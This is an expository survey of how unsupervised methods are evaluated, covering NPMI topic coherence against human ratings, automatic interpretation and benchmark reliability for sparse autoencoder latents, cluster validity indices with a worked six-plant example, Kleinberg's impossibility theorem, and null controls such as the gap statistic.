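NPMI is 1 for words that only appear together and 0 for words that occur independently. It approaches −1 for words that never share a window. Suppose a corpus has a million windows, with "planet" in 1,000 of them, "Mars" in 500 and both words in 100. If the words were unrelated, they would share half a window on average (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0005). They share 200 times as many, so their PMI is log 200, or about 5.30. Dividing by −log 0.0001, or about 9.21, gives an NPMI of 0.58.

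The correction can bring scores closer together for topics that people rate equally highly. Raters gave top marks to both "cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor" and "city, county, district, population, town". The words in the second topic are far more common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the topics' PMI scores were 0.61 and 0.34, and their NPMI scores were 0.59 and 0.52.

### The correlations that justified NPMI

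Lau and colleagues collected new ratings, about eight per topic, for the topics from Chang and colleagues' intruder study. They calculated correlations for single topics and for whole models, using each model's average over its topics. The figures below use a large reference corpus from the same source as the topics.

| Correlation with human ratings | Wikipedia topics | *New York Times* topics |
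|---|---|---|
| PMI, whole models | 0.490 | 0.965 |
| NPMI, whole models | 0.903 | 0.979 |
| PMI, single topics | 0.533 | 0.719 |
| NPMI, single topics | 0.638 | 0.741 |
| One rater against the others, single topics | 0.624 | 0.634 |

For single topics, NPMI matched the average rating slightly better than an individual rater did. The correlations for whole models are higher because errors on single topics partly cancel out in an average, but each was calculated from only nine models (LDA, pLSI and the correlated topic model, each at three sizes). All three types describe documents in similar ways, so the correlations are weak evidence about models that work differently.

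The study also showed that there is no single human standard for a score to match. Ratings and intruder accuracy correlated at about 0.9 for whole models, but only at about 0.65 for single topics. Raters found one topic, which included "business, company, corporation, shareholder", highly coherent, but judges in the intruder test tended to pick "loch" as the intruder, a stray word that belonged to the topic. Conversely, people can easily find an intruder in a meaningless list if it is the most unusual word there.

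### When the topic models changed

Most researchers took these correlations as a reason to stop asking people to judge topics. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers on neural topic models, which fit topics with neural networks and often use word vectors. Every paper claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and none included a systematic human evaluation. Of the 36 that reported an automatic coherence score, 26 used NPMI, but only 10 clearly named the reference corpus, which is needed to reproduce the score. Several counted co-occurrences across whole documents, a setting that nobody had checked against human judgement.

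To find out whether NPMI still worked, Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models, a Dirichlet variational autoencoder (D-VAE) and the embedded topic model (ETM), which builds topics from word vectors. They tried 164 settings for each kind of model and kept the version with the highest NPMI. Each model produced 50 topics from Wikipedia and 50 from the *New York Times*. Crowdworkers rated topics on a three-point scale and, in a separate survey, looked for intruders.

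D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, and LDA came second. The human results were much closer, with average ratings between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3 and average intruder accuracy between 70 and 80 percent. D-VAE did better than LDA in the intruder test but worse in the ratings. Anyone relying on NPMI would have reported a large improvement that the human results barely showed.

Hoyle and colleagues estimated how often such a mistake would happen. They pooled the 150 topics from each collection, drew two random sets of 50 and treated them as the output of two models. They then tested whether the sets differed significantly in their automatic scores and in their human scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. The best metric was C_v, a related score that uses windows of 110 words. About one in five of the significant differences in C_v had no counterpart in the human scores. For NPMI the share was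 between 31 and 48 percent, depending on the collection, the reference corpus and the human task. When NPMI did not differ significantly between the sets, the human scores still did in 47 to 78 percent of cases.

This is partly because D-VAE produced more esoteric topics. Crowdworkers said they knew most of the words over 90 percent of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70 percent of the time for D-VAE. Specialist words seldom occur outside their own subject, so they tend to have high NPMI with one another. The list "inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr, 9mo, nyse, outst, dec" had an NPMI of 0.56, far above the average, but a rating of only 1.60. It comes from company earnings reports and is a sensible topic for a newspaper archive. Conversely, "medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients" had a rating of 2.80 but an NPMI of 0.13, perhaps because such words rarely appear within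 ten words of each other.

The crowdworkers could also misjudge good topics. Only 23 percent found the intruder in a topic with words such as "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "kitchen" and "broker", which come from the newspaper's property listings. An analyst who knew the archive would probably recognise the pattern at once. When Hoyle and colleagues left out answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially, but the automatic metrics still exaggerated the differences between models. They concluded that human tests also need rethinking, and should use judges who know the subject and tasks that resemble an analyst's work. Hoyle's later work on ProxAnn took this approach.

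Earlier studies also used too few people. Hoyle and colleagues estimated from simulated answers that a study needs at least 15 people per topic to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the kind of difference they were looking for. Chang and colleagues had used eight, and Lau and colleagues had relied on Chang's data and a similar number of new ratings.

In the 2021 data, NPMI's rank correlation with human scores for single topics was well below the 2014 figures, at between 0.17 and 0.48 depending on the collection, the reference corpus and the human task. Some of this drop may come from the design. Hoyle and colleagues kept only the versions with the highest NPMI, so most of their topics were fairly good, and correlations shrink when the items differ little in quality. But Hoyle and colleagues also give a reason to expect a real decline. Word vectors encode much of the same co-occurrence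 information that NPMI measures, so a model built on them may reach a high NPMI without describing the documents any better. Some neural models had NPMI values higher than any for which researchers had established a link with human judgement.

The correlations with human judgement from 2010 and 2014 therefore justified using NPMI for the models of that time. A new kind of model can raise the score in a new way, so researchers have to check the score against human judgements again before they use it to decide which model is best.

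### How researchers score descriptions of latents

Co-occurrence scores don't transfer directly to SAEs, because a latent has no word list. The usual substitute is automatic interpretation, which researchers at OpenAI introduced for single neurons in 2023. SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAEs, does it in four steps:

1. It picks 1,000 latents at random and collects texts on which each is most active.
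2. A language model reads these texts and writes a description of the latent.
3. A second language model sees the description and a set of new texts, and predicts which of them activate the latent.
4. The score is the agreement between the predictions and the latent's real activations.

Unlike the intruder test, this score depends on the quality of the description. It also depends on which texts the second model is tested on. Suppose a latent is active only on harmful requests but misses half of them. Its description, "harmful requests", will fit all the texts that activate it. Most other texts contain no harmful request, so the second model will correctly predict that the latent is inactive there. The latent's score will be high unless the sample includes some of the harmful requests it misses.

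### Latents that miss their own concept

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures this kind of failure. It defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that the latent is active on texts similar to those that activate it. For each latent, the researchers collected 15 short passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones like them. The prompt contained no description of the latent, so a poor description could not affect the result. They estimated sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activated the latent.

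They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity, but sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the automatic interpretation score. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

A low figure could also mean that the language model's passages did not contain what they were meant to. To check this, human annotators compared new passages with a latent's original ones, without knowing where the new ones came from. They judged 79 percent of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of passages that did activate it. The sample was only 102 passages and one of the researchers helped annotate it, but the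 two figures are close enough to make bad passages an unlikely explanation for a low figure.

The test covers only some latents, because Tian and colleagues excluded those that were active too rarely and those that often stopped being active when the passages were shortened. Of the 10,000 latents they sampled from the large SAE, 2,061 remained. The excluded latents may well be less sensitive, or respond to patterns that a short passage cannot contain.

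Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of SAE on two models. One likely cause is absorption, in which a latent for a general concept, such as mathematics, stays inactive because a latent for a more specific concept, such as algebra, is active instead. Earlier work with SAEBench, however, found that wider SAEs have better interpretation scores and lower reconstruction error, so a developer who looked only at those two measures would miss the fall in sensitivity.

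An insensitive latent can still lead researchers to a true hypothesis, as Peng and colleagues argued, but it is a bad basis for counting how often a concept occurs in a dataset or for claims about how a model handles every harmful request.

### An audit of SAEBench

Developers usually improve SAEs in small steps, changing the sparsity penalty or the activation function and keeping the change if benchmark scores rise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined whether the scores are precise enough for this. Chanin, who had helped to develop SAEBench, ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The automatic interpretation scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculated that if two SAEs are each scored once on this test, their scores must differ by about 0.016 before anyone can conclude that one is better.

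A repeatable score is not much use if good and bad SAEs get nearly the same value. Chanin therefore trained four SAEs of different designs and scored each at many checkpoints during training. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table is the spread between the SAEs' average scores divided by the fluctuation between successive checkpoints. The variation between runs is the standard deviation over repeated runs on one SAE, as a percentage of the score.

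| Measure | Variation between runs | Signal-to-noise ratio | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | not given | 14.2 | improves |
| Probing, 113 tasks | 0.2% | 5–7 | improves |
| Probing, 5 datasets | 0.3–1.2% | 1.8–4.2 | improves |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.5% | 1.8 | improves |
| Spurious correlation removal | 3–7% | 1.5–3.9 | often gets worse |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 3–39% | 1.1–3.9 | depends on settings |

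In the probing tests, the experimenter trains a classifier on a few latents. The larger version uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), the experimenter trains a classifier on biased data, for instance data in which every doctor is male, then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the experimenter switches off the latents most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for other classes still work.

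SCR and TPP failed badly. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also tested them on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, which make it possible to measure how closely an SAE's directions match the true ones. At the standard setting of ten latents, TPP had almost no correlation with this match (−0.03). SCR had a correlation of 0.65, but it ranked an SAE with perfect directions and activations below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, SCR's correlation was −0.64. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either score.

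Probing with five datasets did better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 on the tasks that best suited the SAEs at the standard setting of 16 latents. But its scores soon reach a ceiling, and on the simplest tasks almost every trained SAE scored above 99 percent, although the match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

This test could not include automatic interpretation, because artificial activations come with no text to describe. Automatic interpretation therefore counts as an acceptable measure because its scores are repeatable and improve during training, without a check against known quality. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each latent received another latent's direction, the interpretation score stayed at 0.790. The procedure uses only when a latent is active and ignores its direction, so a high score is not evidence that the latent would be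 useful for steering. An SAE with random weights scored 0.694, so much of the 0.790 requires no learning, and Chanin cites work in which random baselines match trained SAEs.

Chanin tested SAEs that differ only slightly, as they do in most development work, by training four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants reliably: four measures of reconstruction, two settings of the larger probing test, and one score for changing a single attribute of an entity without affecting others. Automatic interpretation was not among the seven. Different scores also ranked the variants almost independently, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs, so a developer could easily find some score on which a new variant does best.

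### The coherence of topics made from latents

The claim that SAEs make better topic models than earlier methods also depends on automatic scores. Girrbach and Akata used two, both produced by the language model Phi-4. In one, Phi-4 looked for intruders among words drawn from a topic's top 20. In the other, it rated how related the top 20 words were, from 0 to 100. The table shows averages over five text collections, with the best result among the eight competing models in each column.

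| Topics from | Intruders found, 50 topics | Intruders found, 500 topics | Rating, 50 topics | Rating, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 54% | 40% | 77 | 71 |
| Best competing model | 45% | 32% | 70 | 60 |

These gains are sizeable, especially with many topics, where several of the competing models score near the 17 percent expected from guessing. On three image collections, the advantage in the intruder test was much smaller, with 42.6 percent against 42.3 percent at 50 topics. Girrbach and Akata justify using an automatic judge by citing earlier studies in which language models agreed with people, but those studies used topics from other models. Nobody has yet reported whether people also prefer the SAE topics.

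One reason to want that check is that a model's rank evidently depends a great deal on the choice of texts and word lists and on how the models are prepared. D-VAE came last in the intruder test with 50 topics, at 21 percent, but in Hoyle and colleagues' study it had the highest NPMI and did well with human judges. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies differed in all three respects. Another reason is that the way SAE topics are made could raise their scores without giving a better account of the documents. Girrbach and Akata merge latents into topics by clustering them according to the word vectors of their most probable words. This groups words with similar meanings, and the judge gives such groups higher scores. Girrbach and Akata partly addressed this concern by having a language model check separately whether topics fitted their documents.

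The comparison also leaves out LDA. All eight competitors are neural models, even though LDA was competitive with newer models in both the 2021 study and ProxAnn, which used human judges.

### What cheap scores make possible

Despite these faults, much of the research described here could not have happened without automatic scores. Hoyle and colleagues spent $2,084.91 on their surveys, including a pilot, or about $7 for each of the 300 topics. Chanin spent about $30 on language model fees to run automatic interpretation five times on each of four SAEs, with 1,000 latents per run, or at most 0.15 cents per latent. Chanin's study of training used more than 200 SAE snapshots. Having people judge 1,000 latents from each, at $7 per latent, would have cost well over a million dollars.

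Automatic scores let an analyst doing exploratory work try many settings in an afternoon and discard the hopeless ones, and they are good enough for this when the differences between settings are large. They can also be more reproducible than a panel of crowdworkers if researchers publish the reference corpus, the prompts and the judging model.

One way to combine the two kinds of evaluation is to follow Hoyle and colleagues, who used NPMI to choose among 164 settings for each model and asked people only about the winners. Selecting by NPMI may, however, have excluded versions that people would have preferred. Adding a few low-scoring versions to the human test would reveal such mistakes and provide the range of quality needed to measure whether the score still follows human judgement. A test of this size costs a few thousand dollars, so cost is a poor excuse for skipping it when a paper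 claims that its topics or latents are easier for people to understand.

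## Cluster validity indices and whether a right grouping exists

A person can judge a topic by reading its words, but reading the blood values of a cluster of patients may not show whether the patients belong together. Cluster analysts have therefore relied since the 1970s on cluster validity indices, which are numbers that rate a grouping. Internal indices use only the data and the grouping, while external indices compare the grouping with labels from another source. Most real applications have no such labels, so analysts usually run an algorithm with different numbers of clusters and keep the result with the best internal score. This makes sense only if a better score means a better grouping.

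### Two ways to group six plants

The silhouette, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, is one of the most popular internal indices. For each object i, let aᵢ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster. Let bᵢ be its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, meaning the one for which this average is smallest. The object's silhouette is

sᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) / max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

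and the index is the average of sᵢ over all objects. It lies between −1 and 1. A negative sᵢ means that the object is closer, on average, to another cluster than to its own.

Suppose a grower wants to know how far a fungus could spread among six plants. Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering*, mentions this kind of task as one where plants that stand close together must share a cluster. Plants A, B, C and D stand in a row, 3 metres apart. E and F stand opposite C and D in a second row, 4 metres away. If the fungus can jump 3.5 metres, it can spread along a row but not between rows, so the grower needs the groups ABCD and EF. The alternative grouping, AB and CDEF, divides the plants into two compact blocks.

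| Plant | Position in metres | Silhouette, rows | Silhouette, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| B | (3, 0) | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| C | (6, 0) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| D | (9, 0) | −0.25 | 0.47 |
| E | (6, 4) | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| F | (9, 4) | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.42 |

Plant D accounts for most of the difference. In the row grouping, its distances to A, B and C are 9, 6 and 3 metres, so a = 6. Its distances to E and F are 5 and 4 metres, so b = 4.5 and s = (4.5 − 6)/6 = −0.25. D's silhouette is low because A is far away, although the fungus could get from A to D through B and C. The block grouping has the better score, but it separates B from C, which can infect each other. The block grouping would suit a grower installing two water taps, one in the middle of each group, because the plants would average 2.2 metres from their tap instead of 2.5.

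Two other popular indices also favour the blocks. The Calinski–Harabasz index divides the spread between cluster means by the spread within clusters, with a correction for the number of clusters. For a fixed number of clusters, maximising it is the same as minimising the k-means distance. The index is 2.7 for the rows and 7.2 for the blocks. The Davies–Bouldin index, for which lower is better, compares clusters in pairs. For each pair, it adds the two clusters' average distances to their centres and divides by the distance between the centres. It then takes the highest ratio for each cluster and averages these. The result is 0.90 for the rows and 0.63 for the blocks. All three indices use average distances or distances to a centre, which are small when groups are compact and round. A score that used only the shortest distance between the two groups would favour the rows, by 4 metres to 3.

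The usual external index is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is based on pairs of objects. Two groupings agree on a pair if both put it together or both keep it apart. The rows and the blocks agree on 7 of the 15 pairs of plants, a share of R = 0.467. Random groupings with the same cluster sizes would agree on an expected share of E = 0.502. The index rescales R so that chance agreement is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

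ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E)

Here it is −0.07. Measured against the grouping the grower needs, the one with the higher silhouette is slightly worse than chance.

### Large comparisons of indices

Results on six invented points show what can go wrong but not how often. In *An extensive comparative study of cluster validity indices*, Arbelaitz, Gurrutxaga and colleagues (2013) compared 30 internal indices on 720 artificial datasets with known clusters. They ran three algorithms on each dataset with many numbers of clusters. An index succeeded if it gave its best value to the grouping most similar to the true one. Only the silhouette succeeded more than half the time.

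The average success rate across all 30 indices was 52.9 percent when the clusters were well separated and 17.6 percent when they overlapped. It fell from 50.2 percent with two clusters to 24.8 percent with eight, and adding 10 percent of random points cut it to about a third. The indices thus did worst where the clusters were hardest for an analyst to see without them. The silhouette also had an advantage on the artificial data, because Arbelaitz and colleagues drew every cluster from a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions, which gives round clusters. On 20 real datasets, the silhouette fell behind several other indices.

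*Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* (Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena, 2022) used a harsher test. For each index, it supplied the correct number of clusters and searched for the grouping with the highest score. The search started from the results of dozens of algorithms and also from the experts' labels. If it ended on a grouping that the experts had not chosen, that grouping scored higher on the index than theirs. The paper tested 52 indices on 62 datasets. Some datasets have several expert groupings, so it recorded the ARI between the grouping it found and the closest expert one.

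| Method | Average ARI |
|---|---|
| Genie, a hierarchical algorithm, at its best setting | 0.78 |
| Best indices based on near neighbours | 0.72 |
| K-means | 0.50 |
| Calinski–Harabasz, maximised | 0.49 |
| Silhouette, maximised | 0.44 |
| Davies–Bouldin, maximised | 0.31 |

The near-neighbour indices measure only distances between objects that are close to each other, so they can detect a long or curved group. This helps on these datasets, which include rings and spirals, but other data may not contain such shapes. Gagolewski and colleagues developed Genie and most of the near-neighbour indices themselves. They did not test how well an index chooses the number of clusters, and they accept that some of the indices that performed poorly may still be useful for that.

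Chicco et al. (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested six indices on k-means clusters from artificial and biomedical data, and found the silhouette and Davies–Bouldin indices the most reliable. But k-means favors compact clusters, the kind these two indices measure best. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither justifies trusting an index without knowing what shape the clusters should have.

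Even the way of scoring an index can mislead. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025), which covers 26 indices and 16,177 datasets, criticises the common practice of checking whether an index finds the true number of clusters. When the data have four clusters, an algorithm may still produce a bad grouping with four and a good one with three, and an index should not be penalised for favouring the good one. Measuring the correlation between an internal and an external index across many groupings avoids this problem, but the correlation can be high even when the internal index fails to identify the correct number of clusters. In one of the paper's examples it was 0.93, although the internal index changed steadily with the number of clusters, without a peak or dip at the correct number.

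### Kleinberg's theorem and a reply

One might hope to settle such disagreements by writing down what every clustering method should do. Jon Kleinberg tried this in 2002, with three requirements for a function that takes the distances between objects and returns a grouping:

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the grouping. It should not matter whether the grower measures in metres or feet.
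- **Richness.** For every possible grouping, there are some distances for which the function returns it.
- **Consistency.** If distances within clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the function still returns the same grouping.

Kleinberg proved that no function can meet all three requirements, though each sounds harmless. If a function did meet them, then by richness there would be distances d₁ for which it puts all objects in one cluster, and distances d₂ for which it puts every object in a cluster of its own. If we multiply d₂ by a small enough number, every distance becomes shorter than the corresponding distance in d₁. By scale invariance, the function must still keep all the objects separate. But we can also get these same distances by starting from d₁ and moving the members of its single cluster closer together. By consistency, the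 function must then return one cluster, which contradicts the previous result.

Any two of the requirements are compatible. For example, a method that always returns a fixed number of clusters can satisfy scale invariance and consistency, but it cannot satisfy richness, and someone has to choose that number.

Ackerman and Ben-David argued in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that the contradiction comes from how Kleinberg formulated consistency, not from clustering itself. Suppose six clusters form three neighbouring pairs, and the pairs then move far apart from one another. The six clusters are as good as before, but a grouping into three may now be better. Under Kleinberg's axiom, the clustering function must still return the six. *Clustering Redemption*, a later paper on the theorem, describes the reverse case, in which one cluster contracts into two separate subclusters and adding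 a cluster becomes more natural.

Ackerman and Ben-David therefore set requirements for quality measures, which score each grouping, instead of for functions that return a single grouping. Consistency then requires only that a consistent change not worsen the original grouping's score, so another grouping can improve more and overtake it. The three requirements no longer conflict, which Ackerman and Ben-David proved by constructing a measure that meets them all. The measure takes one representative from each cluster and divides every other object's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest. The score is the lowest average ratio that any choice of representatives gives, and lower scores are better. Rescaling all distances leaves the ratios unchanged, and a consistent change cannot make the score worse. The measure also satisfies richness, because any grouping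 gets the best score if all distances are 1 within its clusters and 10 between them.

The reply shows that clusterings can be scored, but it does not single out one score. Ackerman and Ben-David also propose a "weakest link" measure, which meets the same requirements and suits groups that form chains. It divides the longest jump needed to get from one member of a cluster to another through other members by the shortest distance between clusters. Lower scores are better, so for the six plants the rows, at 3/4 = 0.75, beat the blocks, at 4/3 = 1.33. An analyst can therefore meet the requirements with a measure built for chains or one built for clusters around a centre.

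### Judging a clustering by its purpose

If we can't choose between the rows and the blocks mathematically, we might choose by considering why we are grouping the plants. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that it makes no sense to evaluate a clustering algorithm without asking why the user is clustering the data and how they will use the result. They recommend separate evaluation methods for different uses, and a catalogue of clustering problems so that similar applications can share a method.

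Ben-David gives two more tasks whose demands differ from those of the fungus task. Someone who clusters hospital records to find duplicates must above all avoid putting very different records together, because that would merge the records of two patients. An official who draws school districts needs clusters of similar size. Ben-David complains that users choose an algorithm because it is common in their field, runs fast or came with their software, rather than because it suits the task. He compares this to a doctor prescribing a drug because it is cheap.

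Judging a clustering by its purpose is harder when the purpose is to explore, because the analyst may not yet know what a useful result would look like. Arbelaitz and colleagues knew the argument for evaluating clusterings in context, but still thought general comparisons of indices could help people evaluate clusterings for a particular use. This is reasonable as long as the comparison specifies what kinds of cluster it included.

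Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that researchers should say in advance what kind of cluster they are looking for. They can do this even in exploratory work, when they can't say which clusters they expect. Hennig lists 13 properties they might want, including small distances within clusters, gaps between clusters, a good representative at the centre, connected regions of high density, similar sizes, and stability (getting similar clusters from other samples). Some of these conflict. A connected region of high density can be so long that some points in it are very far apart, and giving each cluster a good central representative may require splitting the data where there is no gap.

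The choice then follows from the application. If a database will show one image per cluster, the central image has to represent the rest well. Members of one biological species can vary widely in size, so a method like k-means, which penalises large distances within a cluster, is a bad way to find species. For social classes, the choice of variables matters a lot, since one researcher may define class by ownership and another by education.

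Hennig still considers some groupings better than others. Researchers who want to discover a division that exists whether or not they look for it have to explain how it would show up in the data, and they may turn out to be wrong. Others only need convenient groups, such as market segments. In *Onset of an outline map to get a hold on the jungle*, Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers (2023) make the same distinction between finding and constructing groups, and hold that no dataset has a unique best clustering. They allow researchers to change their aims when the data contain surprises, but warn that choosing later steps of an analysis based on earlier results can bias the conclusions and make researchers too confident. Tukey wanted patterns confirmed on new data for the same reason.

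### Why class labels are a flawed standard

The comparisons above all measure success against a known grouping. For artificial data, this grouping comes from the process that generated the points. For real data, it is usually a set of class labels collected to train classifiers, and those labels may not match the clusters in the data. Hennig gives the example of an attitude survey, where male and female are meaningful categories, but if men and women answer the questions alike, no clustering of the answers should separate them.

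In some extreme cases, Gagolewski and colleagues found that every method did poorly. The best ARI was 0.036 on a standard dataset of sonar signals and 0.181 on a dataset of yeast proteins. Since dozens of very different methods failed, the most likely explanation is that the classes do not form clusters in these measurements. Including such datasets in a benchmark average adds little information about which method is better.

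Data can also contain several good groupings while the labels record only one, as with the newspaper sections and the stories about layoffs. Suppose we have 100 photographs, 25 each of red cups, blue cups, red balls and blue balls, and each is labelled "cup" or "ball". An algorithm that perfectly separates the red objects from the blue ones gets an ARI of −0.01, no better than random guessing. Labelled datasets also tend to assign every object to a class, so an algorithm that correctly sets outliers aside gets a lower score.

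Gagolewski and colleagues partly address this problem by accepting any of several expert groupings, but only 13 of their 62 datasets have more than one. Results also depend on the external index. On real data, Arbelaitz and colleagues found an average success rate of 10.0 percent when they used the ARI to decide which grouping was closest to the labels, and 39.1 percent with another common measure, the variation of information.

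### Dictionary size as the number of clusters

An SAE that could use only one latent at a time, always at the same strength, would have the same objective as k-means, because it would replace each activation with the nearest of a limited set of points. Real SAEs combine several latents at varying strengths, so they do not divide the data into separate groups, but evaluating them raises similar problems. Reconstruction error and sparsity are internal indices, since they need only the activations and the SAE. Tests on labelled concepts, such as the 113 probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, are external indices. The dictionary size, which the developer chooses before training, corresponds to the number of clusters.

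Developers often report reconstruction as explained variance:

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. For k-means, x̂ is the mean of the cluster that x belongs to. Explained variance is then 0 with a single cluster and reaches 1 when every object has its own cluster, even though that grouping is useless. Ackerman and Ben-David show that this is a general problem with the loss functions of clustering algorithms. Even after normalisation, these functions usually favour either finer or coarser groupings, so we can only use them to compare groupings with the same number of clusters.

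SAEs behave the same way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The table shows five of them.

| Latents in the dictionary | Average number active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
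| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error fell with every doubling of the dictionary, while the number of active latents hardly changed once the dictionary reached 3,072 latents. Neither measure indicates a size at which to stop. For clusters, analysts can use the gap statistic, which compares the fall in error with the fall on data without clusters.

Some interpretability researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity with two new methods.

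To test completeness, they added single latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the error falls, the new latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now included twice. Latents whose direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, and did not just describe the same things more coarsely.

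The other latents in the larger SAEs did resemble latents in smaller SAEs. Some of this was expected from feature splitting, a known effect in which a broad latent gives way to several narrow ones. In earlier work, for example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. Leask and colleagues also found an unexpected kind of latent, which resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, as if the larger SAE had combined them.

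The training loss can produce such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and shape, describes a blue square with two active latents. A dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one active latent. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and of length one, the six-latent dictionary has two activations of 1 and a sparsity penalty of 2λ. The nine-latent dictionary has one activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the blue square perfectly, so the nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss, even though the network represents six things. As with the silhouette and the rows of plants, the less suitable description can score better.

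To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. Its 2,304 meta-latents describe each original direction as a sum of about four parts. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, words that start with a capital E and a few others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which supports the idea that large SAEs partly recombine what small ones find separately.

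The evidence that latents are not atomic is weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. Sums of the parts that the meta-SAE found explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latents' directions. A network might also use "Einstein" as a single unit whose direction happens to lie near those of related concepts. The meta-SAE has its own sparsity constraint, so its parts need not be atomic either. Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small language models and remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They do show that making the dictionary larger is unlikely to produce such units, because a larger dictionary both adds missing concepts and combines existing ones.

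Labelled concepts cannot determine the right dictionary size either. If the labels in the example name colours, the six-latent dictionary has one perfect latent for blue, while the nine-latent dictionary has three that each cover only the blue objects of one shape. If the labels name combinations such as "blue square", the nine-latent dictionary has the perfect latent. The ranking therefore depends on how finely someone labelled the data, especially in tests like those of Wu and colleagues, which pick a single latent for each concept. A probe that can add several latents together is less affected.

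Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which is close to Hennig's advice for clusters. The single broad latent is better for flagging all base64 text in a dataset, but finding out whether a model treats digits in such text differently requires the narrower latents, which are only in the larger dictionary.

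## Running the tool where there is nothing to find

Suppose many points lie evenly along a line one metre long. The data contain no clusters, but k-means with k = 2 still returns two by cutting the line in the middle. Points spread evenly over a length L have a variance of L²/12, so the variance is 1/12 before the cut and 1/48 within each half. Splitting the line into two clusters therefore removes 75 percent of the variance. Three clusters would remove 89 percent, and k clusters would remove 1 − 1/k². The two halves also have an average silhouette of 0.63, well above the 0.42 for the higher-scoring grouping of the six plants.

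An analyst who saw only these figures might report two clear groups. A null control guards against this by running the same procedure on data that lack the structure sought, to check whether the real data give a better result. Geneticists build such controls into their screens by including guides that match no gene. In cluster analysis and SAE research, analysts have to construct the null data themselves, and the conclusion depends on how they do it.

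### The gap statistic

Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie turned this comparison into a rule for choosing the number of clusters in 2001. Let Wₖ be the k-means sum of squared distances for a grouping into k clusters. The rule has five steps:

1. Cluster the data with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and record log Wₖ each time.
2. Generate B reference datasets of the same size, drawing each variable uniformly between its lowest and highest value in the real data.
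3. Cluster each reference dataset in the same way, and average its values of log Wₖ over the B datasets.
4. Calculate Gap(k), which is the reference average minus the value for the real data.
5. Choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − sₖ₊₁.

Here sₖ₊₁ is the standard deviation of the reference values at k + 1, multiplied by √(1 + 1/B) to account for the limited number of simulated reference datasets, B. Including this term keeps the analyst from adding a cluster for an improvement that could be simulation noise.

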